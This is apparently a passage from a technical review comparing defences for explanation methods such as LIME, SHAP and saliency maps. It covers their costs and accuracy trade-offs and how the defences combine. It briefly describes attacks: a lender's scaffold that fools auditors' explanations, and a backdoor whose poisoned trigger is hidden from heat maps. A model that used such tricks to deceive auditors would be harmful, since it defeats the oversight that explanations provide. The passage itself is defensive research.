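| Defence | Who pays | One-off cost | Cost per explanation | Change in model accuracy | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic sampling with a generator | Auditor | Training the generator | Thousands of queries for LIME, often far more for IME | None | Model's answers, independent data |
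| Neighbourhood SHAP | Auditor | Choosing a bandwidth | Same queries as Kernel SHAP | None | Model's answers, independent data |
| Deleting suspicious answers | Auditor | Querying the model on real records | Extra queries after each deletion | None | Model's answers, independent data |
| Softplus copy | Whoever explains the model | Almost none | One forward and one backward pass | None | Weights |
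| SmoothGrad | Whoever explains the model | None | About 50 gradients | None | Weights |
| Projection onto the data manifold | Whoever explains the model | About 48 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR-10 | Extra derivatives | None | Weights, real data |
| Replacing batch normalisation | Model's buyer | None | Best with batches of more than five | Small to severe, depending on the backdoor | Weights |
| Hessian penalty | Developer | Extra backward passes in training | None | About 1 point lower at a moderate setting | Weights, training data |
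| Ordinary adversarial training | Developer | About 16 minutes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | None | 12 to 17 points lower | Weights, training data |
| Explanation-aware adversarial training | Developer | About six times as long per epoch | None | 4 to 21 points lower | Weights, training data |

Retraining is done once, while averaging has to be repeated for every explanation. If one gradient takes 10 milliseconds, SmoothGrad adds about half a second to each explanation, so after roughly 2,000 explanations it would have used as much time as the 16 minutes of adversarial training. Retraining could soon take less computation for an operator who explains every prediction.

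Lost accuracy differs from the other drawbacks because it harms patients or applicants. A fall of 12 percentage points means 12 more wrong answers per 100 cases, even if nobody attacks the system. Repairs to the explanation method avoid this because they don't change the model's decisions. The exception is replacing batch normalisation, which changes the network itself.

### Why studies disagree about accuracy

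The effect of regularisation on accuracy varies widely across several 2026 studies. On Imagenette, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Bhusal and colleagues' network by 25 points but raised that of Mehrpanah and colleagues' ResNet-50 by one point.

Mehrpanah and colleagues compared their results with a weak network trained from scratch, which had little accuracy to lose. Bhusal and colleagues' ordinary network and the networks that Hahnemann and colleagues fine-tuned were much more accurate, and both of those studies found large losses in accuracy.

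The size of the attack used in training matters at least as much. Mehrpanah and colleagues limited the attack to a size hundreds of times smaller than Hahnemann and colleagues did, which constrains the network only slightly and should reduce its accuracy little.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the form of regularisation. Dombrowski and colleagues lost little accuracy with a moderate Hessian penalty, though they tested it only against random noise. The large losses seem to come from making predictions resist strong attacks, which a developer may want for other reasons. A developer who wants only steadier heat maps might not need to sacrifice that much accuracy, but a fair test would have to compare the methods using the same starting network and the same attack.

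### Combining defences

An auditor can use realistic queries on a regularised model, since one defence changes the explanation method g and the other changes the model f. Using both could protect against a lender's scaffold and a stranger's altered input. However, the bound by Lin and colleagues suggests that conditional sampling would lose some of the stability gained in training.

For an honest operator, a curvature penalty and SmoothGrad should work well together. SmoothGrad's main drawback is that its average can differ from the network's own gradient, by at most the nearby curvature times the average size of the noise. The Hessian penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues cut the estimated curvature about thirteenfold. If that estimate holds around each image, the penalty lowers the bound on this difference by the same factor.

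There is little direct evidence on combining defences. Bhusal and colleagues added a smoothing block to adversarially trained networks, which improved stability only slightly and reduced accuracy further on Imagenette. Tan and Tian's claim that a robust model's explanations are already robust also suggests that the gains would be modest.

A combined defence may be most useful against a combined attack. Noppel describes an attacker who poisons the training data so that a trigger changes the prediction, then alters each input to hide the trigger from the heat map. Because the victim trains the model, they can use adversarial training to make the map harder to alter. If that works, the trigger should reappear in the heat map, where a tool such as Februus could find and remove it.
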